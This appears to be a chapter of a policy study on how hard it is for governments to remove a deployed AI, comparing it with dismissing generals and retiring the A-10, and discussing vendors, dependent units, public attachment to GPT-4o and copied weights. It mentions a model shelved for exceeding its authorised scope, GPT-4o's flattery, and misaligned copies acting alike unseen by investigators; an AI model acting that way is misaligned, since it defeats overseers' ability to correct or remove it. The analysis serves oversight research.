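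A famous general usually has the trust of his colleagues, public credit for victories, and popular affection all at once. Software can easily have one without the others. The Pentagon staff who delayed giving up Claude trusted it with their daily work, but the public had not credited it with winning anything. People can also become attached to a chatbot that has never done anything of public importance.

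Trust mainly raises T, the capability lost during a changeover, because people who rely on a system work worse without it. Credit and attachment mainly raise P. Credit depends on how people explain past success, and a bad year can change that explanation. Attachment depends less on results, so it may survive a defeat.

### Who took the credit in the Iran war

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, praised AI in a video in March, after American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said advanced AI tools helped American leaders decide faster and could turn work that used to take hours or even days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He did not name any of the tools, and he insisted that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

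Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, came closer to crediting a machine. He told a Senate committee in May that his command had used AI since the first day of the war to warn aircraft of Iranian threats. The tool converted top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and put it in the cockpit within two or three seconds, a job that would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. According to Seck's *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026), Conley said his command had data indicating that this had "saved a lot of aircraft", but he didn't say how many. He also credited his "small team" of specialists, whom he called smart people who had found a solution.

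President Trump credited a company, Palantir, which makes Maven. He wrote on social media that it "has proven to have great war-fighting capabilities and equipment", according to NDTV. He had already banned Claude, one of the models inside Maven. Palantir was more careful. Louis Mosley, its head for the UK and Europe, said that platforms like Maven had been "instrumental" to the American management of the war, but that the military had to remain responsible for how anyone used their output.

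These speakers credited commanders, a team of airmen and a vendor, but none credited a particular model. That is roughly what one would expect from people with careers and contracts to protect. It also makes a popular AI less likely, because a public that hears only about "AI tools" has no name to be loyal to. By contrast, the public knew that the Inchon landing was MacArthur's. An AI that gave the orders itself would be harder to leave out of accounts of the victory, although the officials who had chosen it would still try to take some of the credit.

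### Experiments on praise and blame

Researchers know more about how people blame AI than about how they praise it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) covers both, through an experiment on bail decisions in which an AI or a human either advised or decided. Participants gave AI and human agents similar levels of blame, praise and causal responsibility, though the amount of praise varied with whether the agent had advised or decided. The researchers suggest that people may find it inappropriate to praise an AI as they would a person, since it lacks the mental states that praise normally assumes.

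If praise depends on the role, evidence about advisers is a poor guide to how much credit an AI commander would get. Experiments on blame suggest that autonomy is one factor. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), researchers told 50 people about a user who asked an AI to make money. The AI did so by hacking bank accounts, which the user had not asked for. On average, participants blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 to 45) and also saw it as more of a cause (80.4 to 42.2).

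In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer report three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much a drone system did by itself and asked, among other things, how much people blamed the operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the system's autonomy increased, but their trust in its reliability barely changed.

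People can also use a machine to escape blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a 2019 laboratory experiment at a German university in which participants could do a task themselves or delegate it, some to another person and others to an artificial agent. When the delegated task turned out badly because of the agent, participants who had used an artificial agent escaped some of the blame, while those who had used a person did not. About as many people delegated to the machine as to the human, so avoiding blame doesn't seem to have been their main reason for delegating.

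Not every result fits. Participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) generally blamed AI agents about as much as humans or corporations. The exception was that they blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it avoided harm only by luck. The researchers' best guess is that people avoid blaming a real harm on something that can't be held accountable for it.

None of these experiments involved winning a war. If people give more praise to an AI that acts more autonomously, as they seem to give it more blame, an AI in command would get much more credit for a victory than Claude could have got for preparing briefs, and its human colleagues would get less. It would also be the obvious thing to blame for a defeat.

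### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The removal of GPT-4o is a better test of attachment, though a civilian one. The OpenAI model had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days when, on 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI responded within days by bringing GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers, a faster reinstatement than most dismissed generals could hope for.

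Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that carried the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, during the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13 percent described a practical dependence on it, such as a creative business organised around its habits. Some posts did both. A user who called his companion Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". This is attachment in the strict sense, because no successor, however capable, could have made up for the loss.

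The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have made the anger worse, or at least more political. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 percent used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. The share was 52 percent among posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these, and Lai treats the jump as suggestive. Expressions of grief did not rise in the same way.

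The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a bit like the telegrams of 1951, which made the public look more hostile to Truman than it was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a much larger sample of 61,846 posts in 38 languages from between August 2025 and March 2026. These came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account, which still looks more like a committed minority than a mass movement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28 percent said that nothing else could properly replace it. These shares are approximate because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o.

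Six months later OpenAI tried again, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By Wu's count, posting reached its highest level of the period around that date, well above its level during the successful August protest. This time OpenAI did not give way, although its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use the model through its programming interface.

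In the interval, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their personality, and it gave two weeks' notice of the removal. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That figure comes from the company that removed the model, and it may understate the model's following if it counts people on free accounts, who mostly couldn't choose it. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1 percent could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Still, the quieter protest succeeded where the louder one failed, which suggests that having a successor ready, as Truman did, mattered more than how upset the remaining users were.

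The campaign also worried people who study AI safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies might keep such systems running longer than is technically best. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and one of its technical staff wrote that November that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned". Some of the model's defenders may have been defending the same tendency that its makers distrusted. Nothing in these studies indicates that GPT-4o sought their protection, but pleasing people was enough to make some of them campaign for it.

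### Downloads and bomb-disposal robots

Downloads of Claude rose after the federal ban in February 2026, so a government can make a model more popular by dismissing it. But a download is a weak sign of attachment. Some of the new users probably wanted to support Anthropic's position, and others may only have heard of Claude because of the dispute. Unlike voters angry about MacArthur's dismissal in 1951, they had lost nothing, because the ban left the public version running.

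Soldiers have become attached to machines, though the research is old and the machines were simple. Julie Carpenter, then at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists for research she published in 2013. Some had named their robots, and they described frustration, anger and sadness when an explosion destroyed one. The Washington Post reported in 2007 that a technician took the wreck of a robot he called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop in Baghdad and wanted that robot back rather than a new one.

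The specialists told Carpenter that these feelings did not affect their work. They kept sending robots towards bombs because the robots were there to keep people out of danger. Soldiers can apparently be fond of a machine and still give it up for a good reason. But the specialists may have misjudged themselves, and their robots did physical tasks and gave no advice. Soldiers might feel something closer to loyalty towards an AI whose warnings had kept their unit alive for a year.

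### What a general's following can do

Admirers of a dismissed general can support the general himself, who might take the incumbent's job. An opposition party could campaign to bring back a dismissed AI, but it would have to persuade people to vote for an ordinary politician. That is a weaker threat to the incumbent, and the AI's return would have to compete with other election issues, such as taxes and hospitals.

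A general can also speak for himself, as MacArthur did before Congress. An AI can produce a speech only while someone runs it, and an audience would reasonably suspect that the vendor wrote it. GPT-4o got something like a farewell address when OpenAI asked it to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. Wu lists this among the events that fed the controversy.

Before it is removed, though, a consumer chatbot can talk privately with far more people than any general could meet. A model on a classified network can't, since only staff with clearance can use it. The military AI most likely to become popular is therefore one that civilians also use, as they did Claude. If people used the same model every day and believed it had helped to win a war, their attachment to it might strengthen their belief that it deserved credit, much as MacArthur's fame reinforced respect for his judgement.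 Voters might not care even if the military's version differed considerably from the one on their phones.

### When credit turns to blame

Those who praised AI's role early in the Iran war assumed that the war was going well. By June, Turse (2026) was arguing in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, yet Iran kept fighting. Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed.

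On 26 November, Newsweek published an analysis headlined *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). But O'Connor writes that AI can't take all the blame, and former officials told him that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, had made a similar point early in the war in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, arguing that AI was no good at strategy.

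If Feldstein is right, AI did the job people gave it, but they had picked the wrong measure of success. A commander might be able to say so in his own defence. Readers of the headline got the simpler story that AI had let the president down.

The worst episode was the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Two American missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials who worked on it described its findings to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility, although satellite images had shown a separate school for years. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

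Several people could have caught the mistake. The officials said that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even so, Palantir later added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

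The extent of the AI's role in this remains disputed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the published reporting does not establish that an AI decided by itself to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Cooper's assurance in March that humans always decide had kept the credit with commanders, and after Minab it left them with the responsibility too.

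People can blame AI even when they know that a person was involved. In September, Walker (2026) reported on an analysis by a human writer who had relied on false claims from an AI model, but the headline, *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, gave the AI the main role.

### How credit and blame change P

Public opinion can make an AI easier to remove as well as harder. Americans were already wary of military AI. In a poll for ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, 54 percent were very concerned about weapons that choose and fire on targets without human involvement, and only 21 percent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Maven isn't such a weapon, and a real victory might soften those views. But a general usually starts with some public respect, while an AI would have to earn it from people who dislike the idea of AI in that job. A government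 that withdrew an AI after something like Minab might even gain votes, which would make the political part of P negative.

That would make it easy to remove an AI for the wrong reason. If the Pentagon had removed Maven over Minab and changed nothing else, the old entry would have stayed in the database, and Centcom would still have had only one person working to prevent civilian harm. Officials could also use the removal to avoid blame for their own decisions, as the German experiment suggests people can.

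The overseers of a misaligned AI can't count on such an opportunity. Credit reversed in 2026 because the war went badly, but a misaligned AI might keep winning. Its overseers would then have to remove it while the public was still grateful, based on technical evidence that few voters could judge.

They would also have to deal with the politicians who championed the AI, who have voters even though the AI has none. In January 2026, a month before the war, Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy. He could expel Claude without abandoning that promise, because other companies' models took over the work, and he could present the change as an improvement. Giving the work back to people would have meant admitting that the strategy was a mistake. For a politician in that position, P may be quite small for replacing the system and much larger for returning its role to people.

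## Vendors and dependent units as the AI's defenders

When a government removes an AI, the company that sells it loses revenue, and the units that use it may no longer be able to do part of their work. Politicians who championed the AI also lose, but the company and these units are the core of its constituency, meaning the people and organisations that its removal would hurt and that can make removing it difficult for the government.

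An AI system's vendors and dependent units are a tiny group next to a popular general's following, which can be an advantage. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each person gains little from a campaign and can leave the work to others, while a small group with a lot at stake can organise more easily. Suppose a ministry could save $300 million a year by dropping an AI system. That is $2 for each of 150 million taxpayers, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $2. The vendor stands to lose the whole $300 million, so it will hire lawyers to fight the decision.

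A vendor's defence of its AI also lasts longer than a crowd's defence of a commander. Much of the anger over MacArthur's dismissal had faded by the summer of 1951, but a vendor can pay lobbyists for years and wait for a friendlier defence secretary. The political and legal damage from a removal, P, should therefore shrink more slowly when it comes from a vendor than from a crowd, and it could grow if the vendor keeps winning contracts.

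### Dependence and loyalty

A dependent unit is one that can no longer do part of its work to the same standard without the AI. Dependence is different from loyalty. Officers loyal to a dismissed general want that man back, whereas a dependent unit wants the work done and has no reason to object if someone offers it a substitute that works equally well.

Dependence can even turn leaders against a system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, described such a case in a podcast interview reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). After American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic has called the question routine. Michael said it made him wonder what would happen if the software refused to work during the next operation,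 and he raised this with Hegseth. The Pentagon's leaders then realised how much they relied on one supplier with no alternative.

A president who finds he can't do without a general may decide to keep him happy. Michael instead looked for other suppliers. He said of the AI companies, "I want all of them", because he needed redundancy. Dependence makes removal harder by raising T, the capability lost during the changeover, but it also gives a government a reason to start lowering T before it needs to.

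### What vendors and units can do

Vendors can go to court, as Anthropic did, and the government can support them there. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules.

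Vendors also hire people who know how the Pentagon makes decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 14 large defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials in 2019. AI companies have started to do the same. OpenAI, for example, put Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, in charge of its limits on military use. Hiring her may well have improved those limits, but it also gave OpenAI someone who knows the people who would decide whether to remove the company's AI.

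A less visible method is to send engineers to work alongside the customer's staff. Michael told the podcast that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon and that its rivals had been slower to supply such engineers. If the AI is removed, someone has to rebuild each tool these engineers built for a unit.

Units have quieter methods. They can delay, as some of Claude's users did, or ask for an exemption because an operation is under way. They can also report that their readiness has fallen. American commanders regularly report whether their units can carry out their essential tasks, and summaries of those reports reach Congress. If a unit has reorganised its targeting work around an AI and the AI is then removed, its commander could truthfully report that the unit can only partly do that work. A legislator who wants to keep the system could then cite an official document to the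 defence secretary.

The people who know how badly a unit is coping without the AI are also the people who want it back, so the secretary will find it hard to tell an honest report from an exaggerated one. Rulers have the same trouble with generals who report on the threat they are paid to counter. An AI complicates this further because staff may use it to assess what its own removal would do.

### The Stanley statement

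Most officials who praised AI during the Iran war named no particular model, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, named one in a lawsuit about air pollution.

xAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it had installed at least 27 turbines without the required permits. It asked for penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation and an order to stop the turbines until xAI had the permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that the turbines didn't need them.

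On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the case. It attached a sworn declaration from Stanley, who called Grok's continued operation a matter of "paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only three advanced commercial models suitable for critical work on the military's secret and top-secret networks. He cited the strikes on "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in Iran as a testament to the efficiency that the government version of Grok had made possible.

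More than three months after the four days of bombing, Stanley used the credit given to Grok as a reason not to switch off the turbines that power xAI's data centre. Stanley argued that Grok helped in the war, so the military will need it in future wars. In this argument, Grok has to keep improving to stay useful, and for that xAI needs the data centre and its turbines. Stanley compared data centres to munitions factories, according to Gungor (2026), who covered the declaration for Anadolu Agency.

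The credit itself is open to doubt. In the sentence from the declaration that Gungor quotes, "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows" enabled the strikes. The Justice Department's brief quotes the rest of that sentence but replaces the subject with Grok working through Maven. Stanley did go on to credit Grok, so the lawyers strengthened an existing claim. Gungor also notes a Washington Post report that the military used Claude with Maven to plan attacks on Iran. The makers of at least three products could therefore claim some part in striking the same 2,000 targets, though only one of those makers was fighting a lawsuit.

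Terrill (2026) points out in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley gave no details of how operators had used Grok in combat. Stanley also said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) on the top-secret network each day. That figure shows how much people use Maven, but by itself it doesn't show what Grok contributed. Neither does the target count, which measures speed. Terrill places the 96 hours in the first four days of the war, which included the strike on the school in Minab.

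The later steps are weaker still. The NAACP wanted the turbines to stop until xAI had permits, a much smaller demand than ending Grok. The company had faced the same complaint at its first Memphis site, where it removed 20 turbines and got permits for the 15 it kept, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The Southaven turbines are also hard to describe as irreplaceable, since TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* reports that the company plans to remove its 69 temporary turbines there by July 2027 as it moves to a permanent plant.

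Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that the court did not consider the government's national security concerns "relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The government had itself argued in its brief that it had an absolute right to end the suit and that its reasons didn't matter legally. The judge therefore never had to decide whether Grok was as important as Stanley had sworn it was.

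On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She had still not ruled on the NAACP's May request to stop the turbines while the case continued, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. A month later the government asked for permission to appeal, Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*. The government and the company had lost both rulings, but neither ruling ordered a shutdown. A vendor that can keep operating while it loses in court can do nearly as well as if it had won.

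Nobody in the Pentagon was trying to remove Grok, so the case can't show how a vendor would use wartime credit against the government. But it suggests that when officials praise an AI to get through one dispute, the vendor can use that praise against them in another. If a future defence secretary wanted to drop Grok, xAI's lawyers could quote Stanley's sworn statement that it has features "found in no other frontier AI model".

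The lawsuit also brought in a state government as a defender of the language model. A model can have local defenders because companies train it in data centres, which bring investment to particular districts. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that shutting down the turbines would immediately and substantially disrupt the state's economy. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven.

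### Maven becomes a permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, ten days after Trump ordered Claude out of the government, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg sent a memo that made the Maven Smart System a program of record. A program of record has an established place in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans, so its managers no longer have to find funding each year. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring "stable funding and resourcing", according to DefenseScoop (2026). He wanted it done by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

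Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Maven was already in use at every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations in each region of the world. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report carried in The Business Standard, described the memo as locking in long-term use of Palantir's technology.

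Palantir's Pentagon contracts had been growing for some time. The Pentagon awarded the company a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the limit by $795 million a year later. In August 2025 the Army signed a broader agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years. These figures are ceilings, and the Pentagon may spend less. In August 2026 Feinberg told the Pentagon to provide nearly $244 million through the following March for undisclosed Palantir products, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). Some of that may be for Maven, but there is no public breakdown.

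Maven can be cancelled even with permanent status. American defence contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience, provided it pays for work already done, and Congress can cut a budget line as well as protect it. But someone has to propose ending an established programme and defend the proposal to the legislators who fund it, whereas an experimental tool can end because nobody renews it.

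That March, the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of the models inside Maven, while making Maven itself permanent. Claude's users had to switch models, but Feinberg's memo made it less likely that they would also have to change how they worked.

### The A-10

Maven may be better compared to a weapons programme than to a general. A weapons programme has a manufacturer and a budget, units train around it, and, like an AI, it can't run for president. The closest American example is the A-10, a slow, heavily armoured aircraft designed in the 1970s to destroy tanks and support troops on the ground.

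The A-10 is also about as close as any machine has come to being a popular commander. The Air Force credited it with destroying more than 900 Iraqi tanks in the 1991 Gulf War, and soldiers who had called on it under fire in Iraq and Afghanistan became its most persuasive advocates. In 2014 the Air Force proposed retiring the whole fleet of about 280, which it said would save about $4 billion over five years. It argued that the A-10 was too vulnerable to modern air defences and that other aircraft could do its job.

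Congress repeatedly refused to let the Air Force retire the A-10. Senator Kelly Ayotte, whose husband had flown the aircraft, led the resistance in the Senate. Martha McSally, a former A-10 pilot who represented Tucson, where many were based, opposed retirement in the House. In 2015 an Air Force general told officers that passing information about the aircraft to Congress amounted to treason. The Air Force reprimanded him and removed him from his post. Units evidently had a way to reach sympathetic legislators, and the Air Force's attempt to stop them backfired.

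The Air Force's critics also had a respectable argument. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the service had not worked out clearly enough how it would replace what the A-10 did, which is a complaint about T. A member of Congress who wanted to protect jobs in Tucson could make the same complaint as a soldier who wanted protection in Afghanistan, and an outsider could not easily tell their motives apart.

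Congress began to give way only in the law for fiscal year 2023, which let the Air Force retire 21 of the aircraft from an Indiana unit that was getting F-16 fighters in exchange. Congress allowed another 42 retirements the next year and 56 the year after, leaving 162. In 2025 the Air Force asked to retire all 162 at once. Congress refused again, and the defence authorisation act signed that December required the service to keep at least 103 until 30 September 2026. Twelve years after the first proposal, the Air Force still had to keep more than a third of the fleet it had before the retirements began.

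The A-10's original manufacturer, Fairchild Republic, played no part in defending the aircraft because it had stopped building planes in the 1980s. Other companies had contracts to supply new wings and parts, but the main defenders were pilots, ground troops and legislators with bases to protect. Keeping an AI vendor out of politics would therefore not make its product easy to remove if the units that use it have supporters in Congress.

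In other respects the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of replacing an AI model. A new aircraft takes many years to develop, while an AI company may bring out a better model within months. An A-10 squadron also keeps a particular base busy, and closing the base can hurt the local town. If the Pentagon swaps one model for another, the analysts keep their jobs, and the data centres that trained the old model can usually find other customers.

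Twelve years of delay in removing a misaligned AI could also do far more damage than a delay in retiring an obsolete aircraft. Keeping the A-10 for too long cost money and might have led to pilots' deaths in a war against a stronger enemy, but the harm was roughly what people expected. The government would therefore have a stronger reason to fight the AI's defenders, provided that it could convince Congress of the danger.

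### Programmes that governments did cancel

The A-10's survival is famous partly because defence programmes are often cancelled. An Army review published in 2011 found that the service had cancelled 22 major programmes since 1990, and that these cancellations were costing it more than $3 billion a year.

Nearly all the Army's cancelled programmes were still in development, though, and units had not yet come to rely on them. In 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, stopped production of the F-22 fighter at 187 aircraft. Although Lockheed Martin had suppliers in 44 states, the fighter's supporters in the Senate lost by 58 votes to 40 after President Obama threatened a veto. But Gates had only ended future orders, and pilots kept flying the F-22s already in service.

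A determined president can thus defeat a big contractor with jobs across the country, yet a few hundred old aircraft with no manufacturer behind them can outlast several presidents. The political scientist James Lindsay found in 1990 that the general defence views of members of Congress explained their votes on nuclear weapons better than local contracts did. His evidence is old and covers only nuclear weapons, but the wider pattern suggests that dependent units protect a system at least as well as its vendor does.

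A government that has doubts about an AI model will therefore find it much easier to reject the model during testing than after two years of daily use. But some faults may appear only in use, by which time the units are attached to the model.

### Rival vendors

Rival vendors may be eager to help get an AI dismissed because they have a product to sell, whereas a dismissed general's rivals rarely have much to offer the public.

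The dispute over a second engine for the F-35 fighter is a precedent. For years, Congress paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop the engine, although the Pentagon had come to think one engine was enough. Pratt & Whitney, which made the first engine, lobbied hard against the second. In 2011 the House voted to end the funding and the Pentagon cancelled the project. Both sides had money and supporters in Congress, so neither could win by influence alone, and the Pentagon got what it wanted.

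AI companies could fill Pratt & Whitney's role. OpenAI gained from the ban on Anthropic, whether or not it wanted one. A ready rival lowers T because units can switch to it. It also lowers P because the government can point to continuity and the winning vendor will tell Congress how well things are going.

A rival could also test the model or hire people who had worked on it, and so expose faults that the original vendor would rather hide. Overseers should treat that evidence with some caution, because a rival that gains from the dismissal has a motive to overstate q, the probability of misalignment, just as the incumbent has a motive to understate it. A rival also has little reason to mention a fault that its own model shares.

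Competitors may also hold back. The power used to expel one company this year could be used against another next year, so a vendor with its own safety limits has reason to worry about the precedent. If only two or three companies can work on classified networks, losing one also makes each of the others harder to do without. Stanley defended Grok by pointing to how few such companies there are. The Justice Department's brief itself quotes a presidential memorandum that warns against "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

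### When the maker withdraws the product

An AI's vendor can turn against it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). MacArthur had no equivalent of a vendor that could withdraw him for defects. An allied officer in a coalition is a slightly closer parallel, since his own government can call him home.

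A vendor that finds a fault in its AI has good reasons to act on it. A disaster could cost it far more than one contract, and its engineers may understand the danger before the customer does. If the vendor asks for the system to be removed, the strongest lobbyist for the system is now arguing against it. Congress would find it awkward to insist on buying an AI that its own maker calls unsafe.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before it had any public users, however, so nobody relied on it for their daily work. In that respect it resembles the weapons that the Army cancelled in development. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many users were already attached to, it reversed the decision within days and needed a second attempt to retire the model. A vendor whose product had just helped to win a war would face much more pressure to keep it, from shareholders as well as customers.

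The military may also refuse to let the vendor withdraw, as Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude suggests. And the vendor may be unable to shut down a model on a classified network, as Anthropic told the court. It could stop sending updates and warn the government, but officials would decide whether to act on the warning.

A vendor's power to recall its product is a safeguard if the product is misaligned, but it is a danger if the vendor is unreliable, and a government has to choose its contract terms before it knows which problem it will face. Experience with Anthropic has pushed the Pentagon towards guarding against the vendor. A contract could instead require the company to report serious faults and help with a shutdown, while leaving the final order to the government. That would keep most of the safeguard without giving a private firm a veto over an operation.

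### Which removal the constituency resists most

An AI's defenders agree on less than they seem to. Their interests mostly align when a government proposes to give the AI's work back to people, but diverge when it proposes to replace one model with another.

| Group | Replacing the system | Taking back the role |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the current model | Loses the contract and resists | Loses the contract and resists |
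| Rival vendors | Gain a contract and may press for it | Lose a possible market and resist |
| Vendor of the platform | Loses little if another model fits | Loses much of what it sells |
| Dependent units | Accept it if the new model works | Resist unless they get enough trained people |

The removal of Claude fits the first column fairly well. Anthropic fought in court, its rivals took over the work, and Palantir's platform became permanent. Some units were slow to switch, but Michael could later claim that their soldiers preferred the newer models. If the Pentagon had instead announced that human analysts would go back to doing all of this work, OpenAI, Google and xAI would have had the same reason to object as Anthropic, and Palantir would have had a stronger reason.

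Few organised groups would push to remove the AI. Firms that supply human analysts on contract would gain, some officers might welcome more control over their own work, and civil liberties groups might help. But all of them have far less money than the AI industry, and a unit that has lost the staff who used to do the work can't simply stop using the software.

The division between vendors is useful only while more than one product is acceptable. If one company's model is far ahead, its rivals can't offer the units a real substitute, and the units will see even a replacement as losing the capability. If every company's models share the same fault, switching between them won't remove it. The government would then have to take the role back from AI, against the combined opposition of the companies whose competition had made the earlier replacements easy.

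## What is dismissed when the commander can be copied

When Truman dismissed MacArthur, it was clear whom the order removed, because there was only one MacArthur and he could not be both at home and commanding in Korea. A ministry that dismisses an AI has to specify exactly what it is dismissing, because the same model can run in hundreds of places at once or sit unused on a disk for years.

### Weights, instances, deployments and successors

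Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does its work well. These numbers, called weights, make the model what it is, and they are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. The file does nothing until a computer runs it, and each running copy is called an instance. An instance may last for a single question or for weeks, and thousands can run from one file at once.

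A deployment is the model as a particular unit has set it up, with its own instructions, data feeds and permissions. When people delegate authority to an AI, they give it to a particular deployment. One headquarters may let the model summarise supply reports while another, running the same weights, lets it propose targets. A successor is a new model trained partly on what the old one wrote, with different weights and usually a different name.

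An order can end one form of access to an AI model and leave the others in place. Trump's order of February 2026 targeted the government's deployments of Claude, and Anthropic kept selling the model to the public. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but let software developers keep using it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the public normally loses access to a model when Anthropic retires it, but the company keeps the weights. A headline about an AI's removal could refer to any of these cases.

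### A general with a twin in every brigade

Imagine an army of a hundred brigades, each led by an identical twin of the same general. The twins share the same upbringing, training and memories up to the first day of the war, but since then each has had his own staff and read his own reports. They win, and the public credits "the general" without caring which one, but then one of the twins ignores an order to stop at a river.

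The president would lose almost nothing by dismissing that twin, since a spare brother could take over the brigade the next morning and lead it in the same way. But first the president needs to know why the twin crossed. If his maps were wrong, the other brigades are in no danger, but his replacement will cross too unless somebody corrects the maps. If he crossed because of something in the shared upbringing, any of his brothers might do the same. The president would then have to dismiss all hundred, leaving every brigade without a commander at once.

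An AI's overseers have the same problem. The out-of-date database entry that officials described after the Minab school strike could have misled any model that relied on it. Correcting the data or the permissions can fix a fault in one deployment. But if misalignment comes from training, it is in the weights, and ending one deployment leaves it in every other deployment of the model. Replacing one instance loses almost no capability during the changeover (T), while replacing the weights could lose an enormous amount, so overseers will be tempted to decide that the fault is confined to one deployment.

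Identical commanders also weaken an old safeguard against coups. Officers who plot against a government have to sound one another out, and any of those conversations can expose them. Copies of a misaligned model could act alike without exchanging a message, which would leave investigators nothing to intercept. But investigators who find a fault in one copy's weights know that every exact copy has it, whereas finding one disloyal general reveals little about the others.

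### Archiving the weights

Copying can make it easier for a government to dismiss an AI commander, because the government can reverse the dismissal. A dismissed general ages, takes another job, and may refuse to come back, but a model's archived weights do not change. If the dismissal was a mistake, the government is without the model only until somebody restores it.

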